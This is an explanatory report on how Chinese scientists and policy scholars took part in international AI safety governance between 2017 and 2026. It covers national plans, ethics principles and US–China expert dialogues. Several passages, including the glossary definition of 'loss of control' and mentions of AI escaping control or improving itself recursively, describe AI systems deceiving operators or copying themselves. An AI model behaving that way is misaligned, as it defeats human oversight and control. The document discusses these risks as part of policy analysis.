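# Chinese scientists in international AI safety, 2017 to 2026

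## The 2017 national plan and the people and institutions involved

Between 2017 and 2026 a fairly small group of Chinese scientists, policy scholars and former officials began to take part regularly in international discussion of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). At first they mainly wrote ethical principles. By 2023 some were signing statements with Western colleagues that warned of human extinction, and in February 2025 they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that its leaders describe as China's version of the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the concern back to a handful of technical experts in the late 2010s. The purpose of the Chinese government's main document on AI in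 those years was instead to catch up with the leading countries and then overtake them.

### What the State Council planned

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Four specialists had translated it into English by 1 August, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

Under the plan, China was to match the most advanced AI work elsewhere by 2020 and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to make major theoretical breakthroughs, lead the world in some technologies, and have a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion. The State Council also set goals for rules on the same dates,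 but without measurable targets. China was to have ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, a first body of AI law and the capacity to assess and control AI by 2025, and a more comprehensive legal and ethical system by 2030.

The opening part of the 2017 plan lists risks from AI, including changes in employment, violations of privacy, pressure on law and social ethics, and trouble in international relations, and calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. A later part on safeguards directs officials to work out who bears civil and criminal responsibility when AI does harm, draw up a code of conduct for people who design AI products, prepare for emergencies, and build platforms for testing and certifying systems. It also calls for two tiers of supervision, one for a product's design and one for its use. The plan treats employment as the near-term concern and social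 ethics as the long-term one, and includes neither mass-casualty misuse nor loss of human control in that ordering. The closest mention is "robot alienation", which the plan gives, without explanation, as an example of a problem that all countries share.

The State Council promised in the plan to take an active part in the global governance of AI and to work with other countries on laws and rules. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a US institute that warns of extinction from AI, dates China's willingness to engage from this plan, but the promise takes up only a couple of sentences, which is thin evidence for that claim. Most of the plan's material on foreign cooperation concerns recruiting talent, buying foreign companies, opening research centres abroad and shaping technical standards. The plan also provides for regular contact between universities,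 research institutes, companies and the defence industry, so that AI would move quickly into military use. A foreign government deciding whether its scientists should work with a Chinese laboratory had reason to read that provision as closely as the promise on global governance.

The State Council assigned the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out the plan, and provided for an AI Strategy Advisory Committee to advise on major decisions. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, his 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, Matt Sheehan writes that the ministry probably also wrote most of the plan. The ministry's expert committees went on to write China's first official AI ethics principles, and several of the scholars who later met foreign colleagues had risen through those committees.

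### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (preventing accidents and loss of control) and security (protection against attack or threats to the state), so anyone who reads these documents in English depends on the translator's choice between the two.

The plan's goal for 2025 reads differently depending on the translation. In DigiChina's version, China will have formed "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by then. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' translation of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) has "safety assessment and control capabilities". "Security" suggests an agency guarding the state and its networks, while "safety" suggests engineers testing whether a system behaves as it should. Neither translation is wrong. The measures for this goal begin with national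 security and the protection of secrets, then move on to employment, ethics and product testing.

Chinese organisations have the same difficulty when they translate their own documents. At the launch of CnAISDA, the organisers handed out a document in Chinese and English, which Singer and colleagues reprint. In one of its six proposals, one Chinese sentence uses *anquan* three times. The first is translated as "safety" and the other two as "security".

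Observers disagree about how much weight foreign readers should give Chinese promises about *anquan*. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by Alex Colville, is sceptical. It examines standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued in March 2025. They require developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. CSET's translators likewise found physical safety, disinformation and the censorship of criticism of the Communist Party under one heading in *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a draft standard on training data.

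Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, read a more senior text differently. At its Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, the party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appears in the plenum's decision alongside provisions on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while AI-generated content is covered in another section. Sheehan concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, although they did not specify which. Both readings can be right, because they concern different documents and the meaning of *anquan* depends on context. Where the context leaves the meaning unclear, Sheehan writes "safety/security".

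### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale. Singer and colleagues give as examples AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, help with developing dangerous pathogens, and systems that escape human control. Only the first two require a person who intends harm. China and the United States both accepted this distinction in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes as separating "potential intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control".

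AI scientists disagree about how likely such events are and when they might happen. Some people in AI policy think the subject distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased sentencing algorithms. Chinese scientists are divided too. Sheehan reports that at a 2024 conference in Shanghai, one leading computer scientist called human-level AI a distant possibility, while two others wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

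### Talks between governments and talks between experts

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track 1 meetings are talks between governments. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) uses "Track 1.5" for high-level meetings that officials attend in a quasi-official capacity, and "Track 2" for meetings of typically 15 to 20 unofficial participants, such as academics, journalists and other experts.

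The United States and China have held all of these kinds of dialogue on AI. In May 2024, government envoys met in Geneva while unofficial experts with close government ties met in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In a mixed, or Track 1.5, dialogue in Beijing on 25 August 2026, Chinese agencies and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society, according to the summary in MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues count the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), closed meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023, as Track 2 in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025).

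Unofficial dialogues can still have close ties to government. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a Track 2 meeting on the digital economy in Beijing, where former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry spoke off the record and then drew up recommendations. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, explains the appeal of such talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Participants can try out ideas for which neither government has to answer, and officials, who rarely have a hundred hours to spend on one question, can take up the ideas they like and disown the rest. The drawback is that participants cannot commit a government to anything.

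### Professors who advise the state

In China, private experts are hard to distinguish from officials. University presidents are generally Communist Party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and academics are often the people who bring technical knowledge and foreign ideas to senior leaders. Technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy in the United States, but Chinese executives, in Sheehan's account, are less eager and less able to shape the debate in public, and professors tend to fill the government's advisory bodies instead.

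Xue Lan's career is the clearest case. He is a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua, where he is also dean of Schwarzman College, a master's programme that draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China. His Brookings profile places him in the institution's China centre and lists him as counselor to the State Council and chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. He led the advisory body that wrote the science ministry's ethical norms of 2021. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* records that he took part in a discussion on Capitol Hill in spring 2026. These posts are all public, and holding them together is not unusual in the Chinese system.

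Professors have lectured China's top leaders on AI. The Politburo, the party's leading body, holds regular two-hour "collective study sessions" on subjects that the general secretary considers a priority, according to ChinaTalk. By the spring of 2025 it had held two on AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and director of a large AI laboratory, lectured at the 2018 session. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the April 2025 session and made policy suggestions, according to the official report, which was translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

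For foreign participants, this double role is both useful and limiting. An adviser to the State Council can take an argument home from a meeting abroad, but is not free to depart far from the party's position while there. China Media Project stresses this constraint. Colville notes that two scientists who had written with Singer and Sheehan on international AI safety also contributed to the regulator's standards, which put socialist values at the top of their list. This could equally be a sign that people who worry about catastrophic risk help shape Chinese rules, and both interpretations are probably right.

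Another limit, according to Sheehan, is that throughout the Chinese system the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners. A professor's signature on a joint statement is good evidence of what an influential adviser thinks, but much weaker evidence of what the party will do.

Power over AI policy lies mostly with the ministries and the party bodies above them. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that the Cyberspace Administration clearly led on regulation, with think tanks and scholars contributing ideas. The Cyberspace Administration has since written most of the binding rules. After the release of ChatGPT, the leadership also asked the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across government. The science ministry, which had run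 the 2017 plan, became the office of a party commission in 2023 and now has less to do with domestic regulation. Its vice minister represented China at the first international AI safety summit that year, although the ministry was not the one writing the rules.

The scientists work mainly at Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two state-backed laboratories, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and colleagues count Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng (see the table below) among the people who built CnAISDA. Family names come first, except for Andrew Yao and Brian Tse.

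| Person | Position and part in the engagement |
|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua computer scientist, winner of the Turing Award (the field's highest prize) and a convener of IDAIS |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Former president of the search company Baidu, later at Tsinghua; senior adviser to an international scientific report on AI safety |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua policy scholar, State Council counselor and chair of the national expert committee on AI governance |
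| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI |
| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs; head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy |
| Zhou Bowen | Director and chief scientist of the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Brian Tse | Founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety |

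### Three phases

The engagement falls roughly into three phases. Sheehan puts the first break at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which senior Chinese scientists spoke about AI safety far more often. The second break came in early 2025, when China gained a body to represent it among the AI safety institutes and a new US administration turned away from the language of safety. The boundaries are loose, and some work spans all three phases, such as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which began in 2019.

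| Phase | Events in China | Events with foreign counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | July 2017: national AI plan<br>2018: first Politburo study session on AI<br>2019: first AI principles<br>September 2021: science ministry's ethical norms | 2019: start of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue |
| 2023–2024 | June 2023: BAAI forum on frontier AI safety<br>October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative<br>July 2024: Third Plenum decision<br>December 2024: safety commitments by Chinese AI companies | May 2023: one-sentence statement on extinction risk<br>October 2023: first IDAIS meeting<br>November 2023: Bletchley summit<br>May 2024: US–China government talks in Geneva<br>November 2024: Biden–Xi agreement on AI and nuclear weapons |
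| 2025–2026 | April 2025: second Politburo study session on AI<br>July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan<br>July 2026: Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai | February 2025: launch of CnAISDA in Paris<br>March 2025: BAAI's entry on the US Entity List, which restricts exports<br>May 2026: Trump–Xi agreement to start official AI talks<br>August 2026: third China–US Track 1.5 dialogue |

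## Writing ethics principles, 2017 to 2022

When Chinese institutions published their best-known AI principles in 2019, they could draw on many earlier sets. Zeng Yi and two colleagues had already collected more than 20 from around the world and compared their wording. Security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability and fairness came up repeatedly. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) describes this comparison and adds an early Chinese case, the principles that the internet company Tencent announced in 2018.

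Four Chinese texts, none legally binding, followed between 2019 and 2021. A handful of people wrote most of them and later spoke for China abroad on much more serious risks.

### The Beijing AI Principles, May 2019

BAAI launched the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. Zeng led the drafting. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an alliance of AI companies endorsed the text the same day. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the endorsers. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), published the day after the launch, lists the three companies only as members of the alliance, which is a weaker commitment than endorsing the principles individually.

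The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* contains fifteen principles: seven for research and development, three for use and five for governance. Under these principles, developers should respect human dignity and autonomy, reduce bias, and make their systems easier to trace and audit. Users should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data when something unexpected happens. Governments and companies should be cautious about uses of AI that could have a huge effect on employment, and should cooperate across borders to avoid a "malicious AI race". In the principle on controlling risks, the Chinese word *anquan* is translated as "security" for data, "safety and security" for the AI system and "safety" for its surroundings.

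The fifteenth principle, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on "the potential risks of Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". AGI usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The Stanley Center (2020), a US policy organisation, quotes the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The principle also calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature in the future, but it does not specify what the risks are, how likely they are or who should pay for the research.

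The idea had appeared in China before. A year earlier, *The Bostrom of China*, an issue of Ding's newsletter of translations, was devoted to a long essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang on the risks of superintelligence. Zhao wrote as an individual, but in May 2019 two leading universities and a state-backed laboratory signed a text that treated superintelligence as a proper subject for research.

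### The science ministry's committee, June 2019

The science ministry set up its expert committee on AI governance in early 2019. Fu gives the month as February in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, while New America's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) gives March. The committee was to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation. Xue Lan chaired it. The other members were Zeng, three academics from Peking University and two universities in Shanghai, and two men from industry: Zhou Bowen, then at the online retailer JD.com and later head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Yin Qi of Megvii, a facial recognition company. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting.

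On 17 June the committee published eight Governance Principles. CISS, the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying heads, names Zeng as a major drafter. So he had a large part in both of the year's main texts, published less than a month apart. Xue told China Daily that AI was changing everything in society, from economic structures to national security and international relations.

The eight principles cover harmony with human values, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and "agile governance", meaning rules that keep up with the technology. Under these headings, the committee wanted people to be able to revoke permission to use their data and no company to monopolise data or platforms. It also repeated, almost word for word, the 2017 plan's goal of building a capacity to assess and manage AI *anquan*.

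The committee refers to more powerful AI in the last sentence of its last principle. In New America's translation, China should anticipate "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". The official English version, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has "the potential risks of higher level of AI in the future". In the Chinese original (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019), "future" modifies "AI" rather than "risks". A literal translation would be "the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future", so the official English is clumsy but closer. The committee was asking for continued study of systems that did not yet exist, though it left out the words AGI and superintelligence, which Zeng's other text had used three weeks earlier.

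The committee could advise the ministry but not punish anyone. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, calls the eight principles "aspirational" in its entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). On 31 May, an industry alliance with close ties to another ministry had also published a draft pledge of self-discipline. The alliance had more than 250 regular members, but New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* pointed out that the draft did not make clear whether all of them would sign.

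### Fu Ying's principles for international norms

Fu, the former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote for diplomats and security scholars. According to Singer and colleagues, by 2019 she had led the development of a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe/secure and controllable. The six principles covered human welfare, safety, shared benefits, peace, the rule of law and cooperation. Under peace, her group wanted countries to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, a subject that neither the Beijing AI Principles nor the science ministry's committee addressed. The principles were a university research group's proposal, which no government adopted and no company signed.

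Fu had a diplomat's ability to bring foreign security experts together, which the computer scientists lacked. On 9 July 2019 she chaired a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security conference in Beijing. Chinese scholars presented the Beijing AI Principles and the Governance Principles, which were only weeks old. The audience included people from the US think tanks Brookings, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the IEEE, an engineers' association that was writing its own ethical standards. Zeng told them that China needed a strategic design for AI over the next 30 to 40 years.

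The discussion was mostly about nearer-term issues. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm institute warned that autonomy in missile systems could contribute to arms races. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued that people must keep control of military decisions. Rand Waltzman of RAND thought hackers were the biggest problem and that nobody was paying them enough attention. Sun Maosong, a Tsinghua computer scientist, said that AI could still do very little outside narrow tasks and that policymakers should not write rules too early.

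Fu had a similar view of superhuman AI. In November 2019 she spoke at a forum in Beijing alongside Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The English text of her remarks, *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (Fu, 2019), begins by calling "super smart" AI a distant prospect. Her concern that year was conflict between states, so it would be wrong to read her principle on controllable AI as a warning about superhuman AI.

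Fu was also worried about how Americans read Chinese documents. In *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*, the Chinese text of the same speech, she insisted that China aimed to become one of the world's innovation centres, not the only one. That is a more modest goal than the one in DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan. She added that if the United States pushed the two countries' technology sectors apart, China would have to look for other partners or solve its problems alone.

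### The OECD and G20 principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles on 22 May 2019, three days before the launch in Beijing. China is not a member and did not sign them. But it belongs to the G20, the group of large economies, whose ministers adopted the five central OECD principles at a meeting in Japan on 8 and 9 June, about a week before Xue's committee published. Zhu and Chen (2022), both from Tsinghua, write in *Building "AI for Good" Community with Shared Future* that China took an active part in forming the G20 principles. It may have done so in the negotiations, but because the G20 used the OECD's wording, China had little room to contribute to the text.

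The Chinese and international texts are very similar on most points. All of them say that AI should benefit people, treat them fairly, work reliably and be explainable, and that someone should be accountable when it fails. Zeng and his colleagues had found roughly the same principles in the earlier documents.

The differences are partly political. The OECD and the G20 ask developers to respect democratic values as well as human rights and the rule of law. Xue's committee mentions human rights but not democracy, and puts "safeguarding societal security" in the same clause as human rights. It also wants any international framework to show "full respect for each country's principles and practices", which protects the Chinese system from outside judgement. The Chinese texts also contain more about economic development, including the gap between rich and poor regions.

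The other difference is that both Chinese texts mention AGI, superintelligence or more advanced systems, if only in a final clause, while the OECD and G20 principles do not. Western governments had not yet put concern about superhuman AI in their own principles, so it more likely reached China through the literature that scientists everywhere were reading, including Bostrom, than from those governments after 2022.

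### From controllable systems to human control

The wording on control shows how the principles developed. The table lists the main versions in order, ending with the initiative Xi Jinping announced in 2023.

| Date | Text | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|
| By 2019 | Fu Ying's principles | AI should be safe/secure and controllable |
| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems |
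| May and June 2019 | OECD and G20 principles | Build in safeguards, such as a capacity for human determination |
| June 2019 | Governance Principles | Keep improving "transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability" |
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms | "Ensure that AI is always under human control" |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

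In the Chinese texts of 2019, control is a quality that engineers should improve by degrees, like reliability. The term could also have a political meaning. Sheehan notes that senior party leaders had for years called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and that the context pointed to national security and China's sovereign control of the technology. The word "controllable" alone is therefore weak evidence that a drafter feared a machine might escape its operators.

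The wording changed on 25 September 2021, when Xue's committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. The document has six basic norms and 18 specific requirements for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. In CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the fourth basic norm gives people full power to make their own decisions, the right to accept or refuse an AI service, and the right to withdraw from it or shut the system down at any time. It also requires that AI "always" be under human control. Under the fifth norm, humans are ultimately responsible.

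Sheehan calls this the first hint that concerns about frontier AI safety were entering policy discussion, and Singer and colleagues also date the first significant sign to this document. The sentence fits a fear of losing control of powerful AI, but it also fits a complaint about pushy software. Three of the four rights are what a customer would want from an app. The committee's account of the drafting lists public worries about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, and does not mention runaway systems. None of the six basic norms refers to AGI or to more advanced AI, and under the sixth, people should not "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks".

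The June 2019 clause on more advanced future AI is arguably a better candidate for the first sign. The same committee issued it more than two years before the 2021 text, and it almost certainly refers to systems stronger than those of the day. The clause called only for research and foresight, which is weaker than the 2021 text's demand about control. Together, the two passages show that the committee had considered the subject, but not how worried it was.

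By 2021, a Chinese research paper had stated the danger far more plainly than any of the four sets of principles. In it, Gao Wen, the laboratory director who had lectured the Politburo in 2018, and his coauthors described how an AGI might repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. They wrote that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

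### UNESCO and joint academic work

Chinese experts played a larger part in the next international text. UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, decided in November 2019 to write a global standard on AI ethics, as its *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) recounts. Zeng was a member of the international group of 24 experts who wrote the first version. Governments then negotiated the text, agreed on a draft in June 2021 and adopted it that November. China was one of the 193 member states, but the United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

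UNESCO's text goes further than the OECD's on human control of AI. It says people may hand over control to an AI system in limited circumstances, but the decision to do so stays with them, and as a rule they should not leave life and death decisions to a machine. It also says governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted that sentence while running one of the world's largest surveillance systems, which suggests that a government could agree to the text without changing what it did.

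In 2020 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and Yang Liu of Cambridge wrote *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* with Zeng and Zhe Liu, a philosopher at Peking University. They argued that mistrust between East Asia and both Europe and North America came more from misunderstanding, and less from real disagreement about values, than people supposed. They thought cooperation was possible even where values did differ, because countries do not need common standards in every area of AI, and because people can agree on a practical rule, such as testing a system before release, for different reasons. The paper recommended that researchers translate key documents, exchange staff and set joint research agendas.

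The 2019 texts give this argument some support. The OECD and the Chinese committee disagreed about democracy but wrote nearly the same sentences about reliability and accountability. Even if the argument is right, checking whether anyone follows the principles is much harder than agreeing on their wording, and a good translation will not reassure a government that suspects its rival of cheating.

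Wu and two colleagues, including Huang Tiejun, a member of Xue's committee, were gloomier that year about what had been achieved. They found that governments had taken no joint action across borders. The main research conference on fairness in AI, which had drawn more than 500 people, was not well known among Chinese AI researchers. Inside China, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers who studied AI ethics mostly worked separately from one another.

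Companies did not fill the gap. In October 2018, Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, a mostly American consortium that develops good practice for the industry. Wu and colleagues cited this as an example of Chinese firms' involvement abroad, but Baidu left in 2020.

### Did the principles matter?

One objection to these documents is that they bound nobody. CSET's translators note that the Ethical Norms do not specify how they would be enforced or mention any punishment. The three earlier Chinese texts were no stronger. The membership of Xue's committee strengthens the objection. One member, Yin Qi of Megvii, helped to promise respect for personal privacy in June 2019. That October, the US government put Megvii on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the company, over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

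There was no agreed test for the principle that AI must be "controllable," so even a company that wanted to comply would have struggled to prove that it had. Wu and colleagues explain that engineers can test a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, by feeding it inputs altered to fool it, but there are far too many possible alterations to try them all. The alternative is to prove mathematically that the network behaves properly on every input. Such proofs are extremely hard to compute even for simple properties, and in 2020 no method worked for large modern systems.

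The OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts were not binding either, so this weakness was common to AI ethics principles generally, not specific to the Chinese ones. The case for the principles rests on their lasting effects, for which the evidence is better but uneven.

Tsinghua set up an Institute for AI International Governance. Xue leads it, and Fu became its honorary dean. Fabrizio Hochschild, a UN under-secretary-general, spoke at a Tsinghua forum on AI cooperation that the UN Development Programme supported. In February 2025, the institute co-hosted the Paris event where CnAISDA made its first public appearance.

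The careers are harder to interpret. Xue, Zeng and Fu all helped to build CnAISDA, and all three had worked on principles in 2019. But Fu had been a vice minister and an ambassador long before she wrote about AI, and Xue was already an established government adviser, so foreign hosts would probably have invited both of them anyway. Zeng's career is stronger evidence that work on principles led to later international roles. He drafted principles in China and worked on UNESCO's text, then joined the UN's advisory body on AI and signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Each step could plausibly have led to the next, although his research on AI ethics might have been enough to bring the invitations.

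Xi's initiative of October 2023 also repeats the 2021 sentence on human control almost unchanged, which is the clearest sign that the committee's work reached the top of the party. Sheehan describes the Ethical Norms as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the leadership's views, but he concludes that Xi's initiative made human control a principle endorsed by the top leaders.

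In April 2026 China released a trial regulation on the ethics review of AI projects. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* describes the earlier draft, under which committees would review AI activities and check approved ones again at least once a year. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk, would need a second review by outside experts and a check every six months. In an emergency, a committee would normally have 72 hours to decide.

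## Unofficial US–China security dialogues and US limits on scientific contact

In October 2019 a group of Chinese and American experts met in Beijing for a day to discuss how armed forces should use AI. That same month the US Commerce Department put Megvii and seven other Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Since then, former officials from the two countries have talked regularly about some of the most sensitive uses of AI, while ordinary scientific work between the countries has become riskier and more closely watched.

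### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI that Fu Ying chaired at the World Peace Forum in July 2019. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), recalls in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that people from Brookings approached Fu afterwards and proposed bilateral talks. Chris Meserole, who helped start them on the American side, was worried that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. He feared that if each country built up military AI without knowing the other's intentions, a misunderstanding could lead to a war that neither wanted. He also thought that norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and then spread to other countries, and he hoped that norms on AI would do the same.

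Fu's first American counterpart was John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, later took over the US delegation. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the meetings. The teams met in Munich in February 2020, then online during the pandemic, and have since met in third countries. By Xiao's count in early 2025, nearly 30 Chinese experts and more than 20 Americans had contributed.

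Most of the people in such talks come from foreign policy or the military. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complain that Track 2 meetings on AI include too few scientists and people from industry, and so focus on geopolitics and neglect technical safety. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because Sun Chenghao takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

The participants kept their findings confidential for the first 15 months. Early on, each team wrote memos for the other, and Meserole thinks the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If a government believes its rival does not understand the dangers, it will expect the rival to deploy weapons recklessly, which gives it a reason to cut corners itself. The memos weakened that reason by showing that both sides knew about the problems.

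Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, added hypothetical cases about accidents with AI-enabled weapons, disinformation and the use of AI alongside nuclear weapons. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. At later meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams, trying to stop an accident from escalating. The two sides took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed what it feared most. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar from Shanghai, remembers players repeatedly insisting on keeping a human in the loop. Experts in a conference room have every reason to say this, and a game cannot show what commanders would do with only minutes to decide.

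### Two glossaries

The teams also found that they lacked common definitions of basic terms. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they began comparing how their governments' agencies defined these terms, starting with six that included autonomous weapons systems and human–machine interaction, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

Brookings (2024) published the American glossary on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The Chinese team released its own glossary, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Each side wrote its own definitions and neither adopted the other's, so China Daily's description of the result as a shared glossary is misleading. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on the terms, says the purpose was to learn why the definitions differ.

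Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) is therefore right that no agreed glossary exists, but wrong that the American side leaves out "meaningful human control". The US glossary lists three conditions for it: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and the weapon and its operators have had proper testing and training.

The American definition of catastrophic risk covers events that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An AI-aided attack that killed 100,000 Americans would fall far short of that threshold. "Loss of control" has no numerical threshold and means that people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. These definitions have no official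 standing in either country.

### From weapons to loss of control

The two leaders, Fu and Allen (2020), published the first results as a pair of essays in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The teams had discussed which targets and training data should be off limits, how to keep an attack proportionate, and what the two countries could do about international norms. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that the talks should continue. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that commanders would know how much human involvement each required. Fu thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons was unrealistic.

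By April 2024 the teams had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle that November, and Kahl presents this as a success for the dialogue. The order of events fits his account, but the US had already written human control into its nuclear policy in 2022, so the talks could at most have helped persuade Beijing.

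The agenda, which had been entirely about military AI in 2019, then moved towards the risks of advanced AI in general. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them (CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025). At the thirteenth, in Dubai that November, more than 30 participants worked on a system for ranking risks and played out scenarios about non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025). The fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026, had more than 40 participants, and its subjects included loss of control, biological security and methods of aligning AI with human intentions (CISS, 2026).

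The participants still disagreed about how powerful AI will become. In January 2025 Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, said that his Chinese colleagues were more doubtful about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Dong attributed the difference partly to philosophy and partly to the Chinese industry's focus on practical applications. People who disagree about AGI can still find loss of control worth discussing, because even a military system less intelligent than humans could do something its operators cannot stop.

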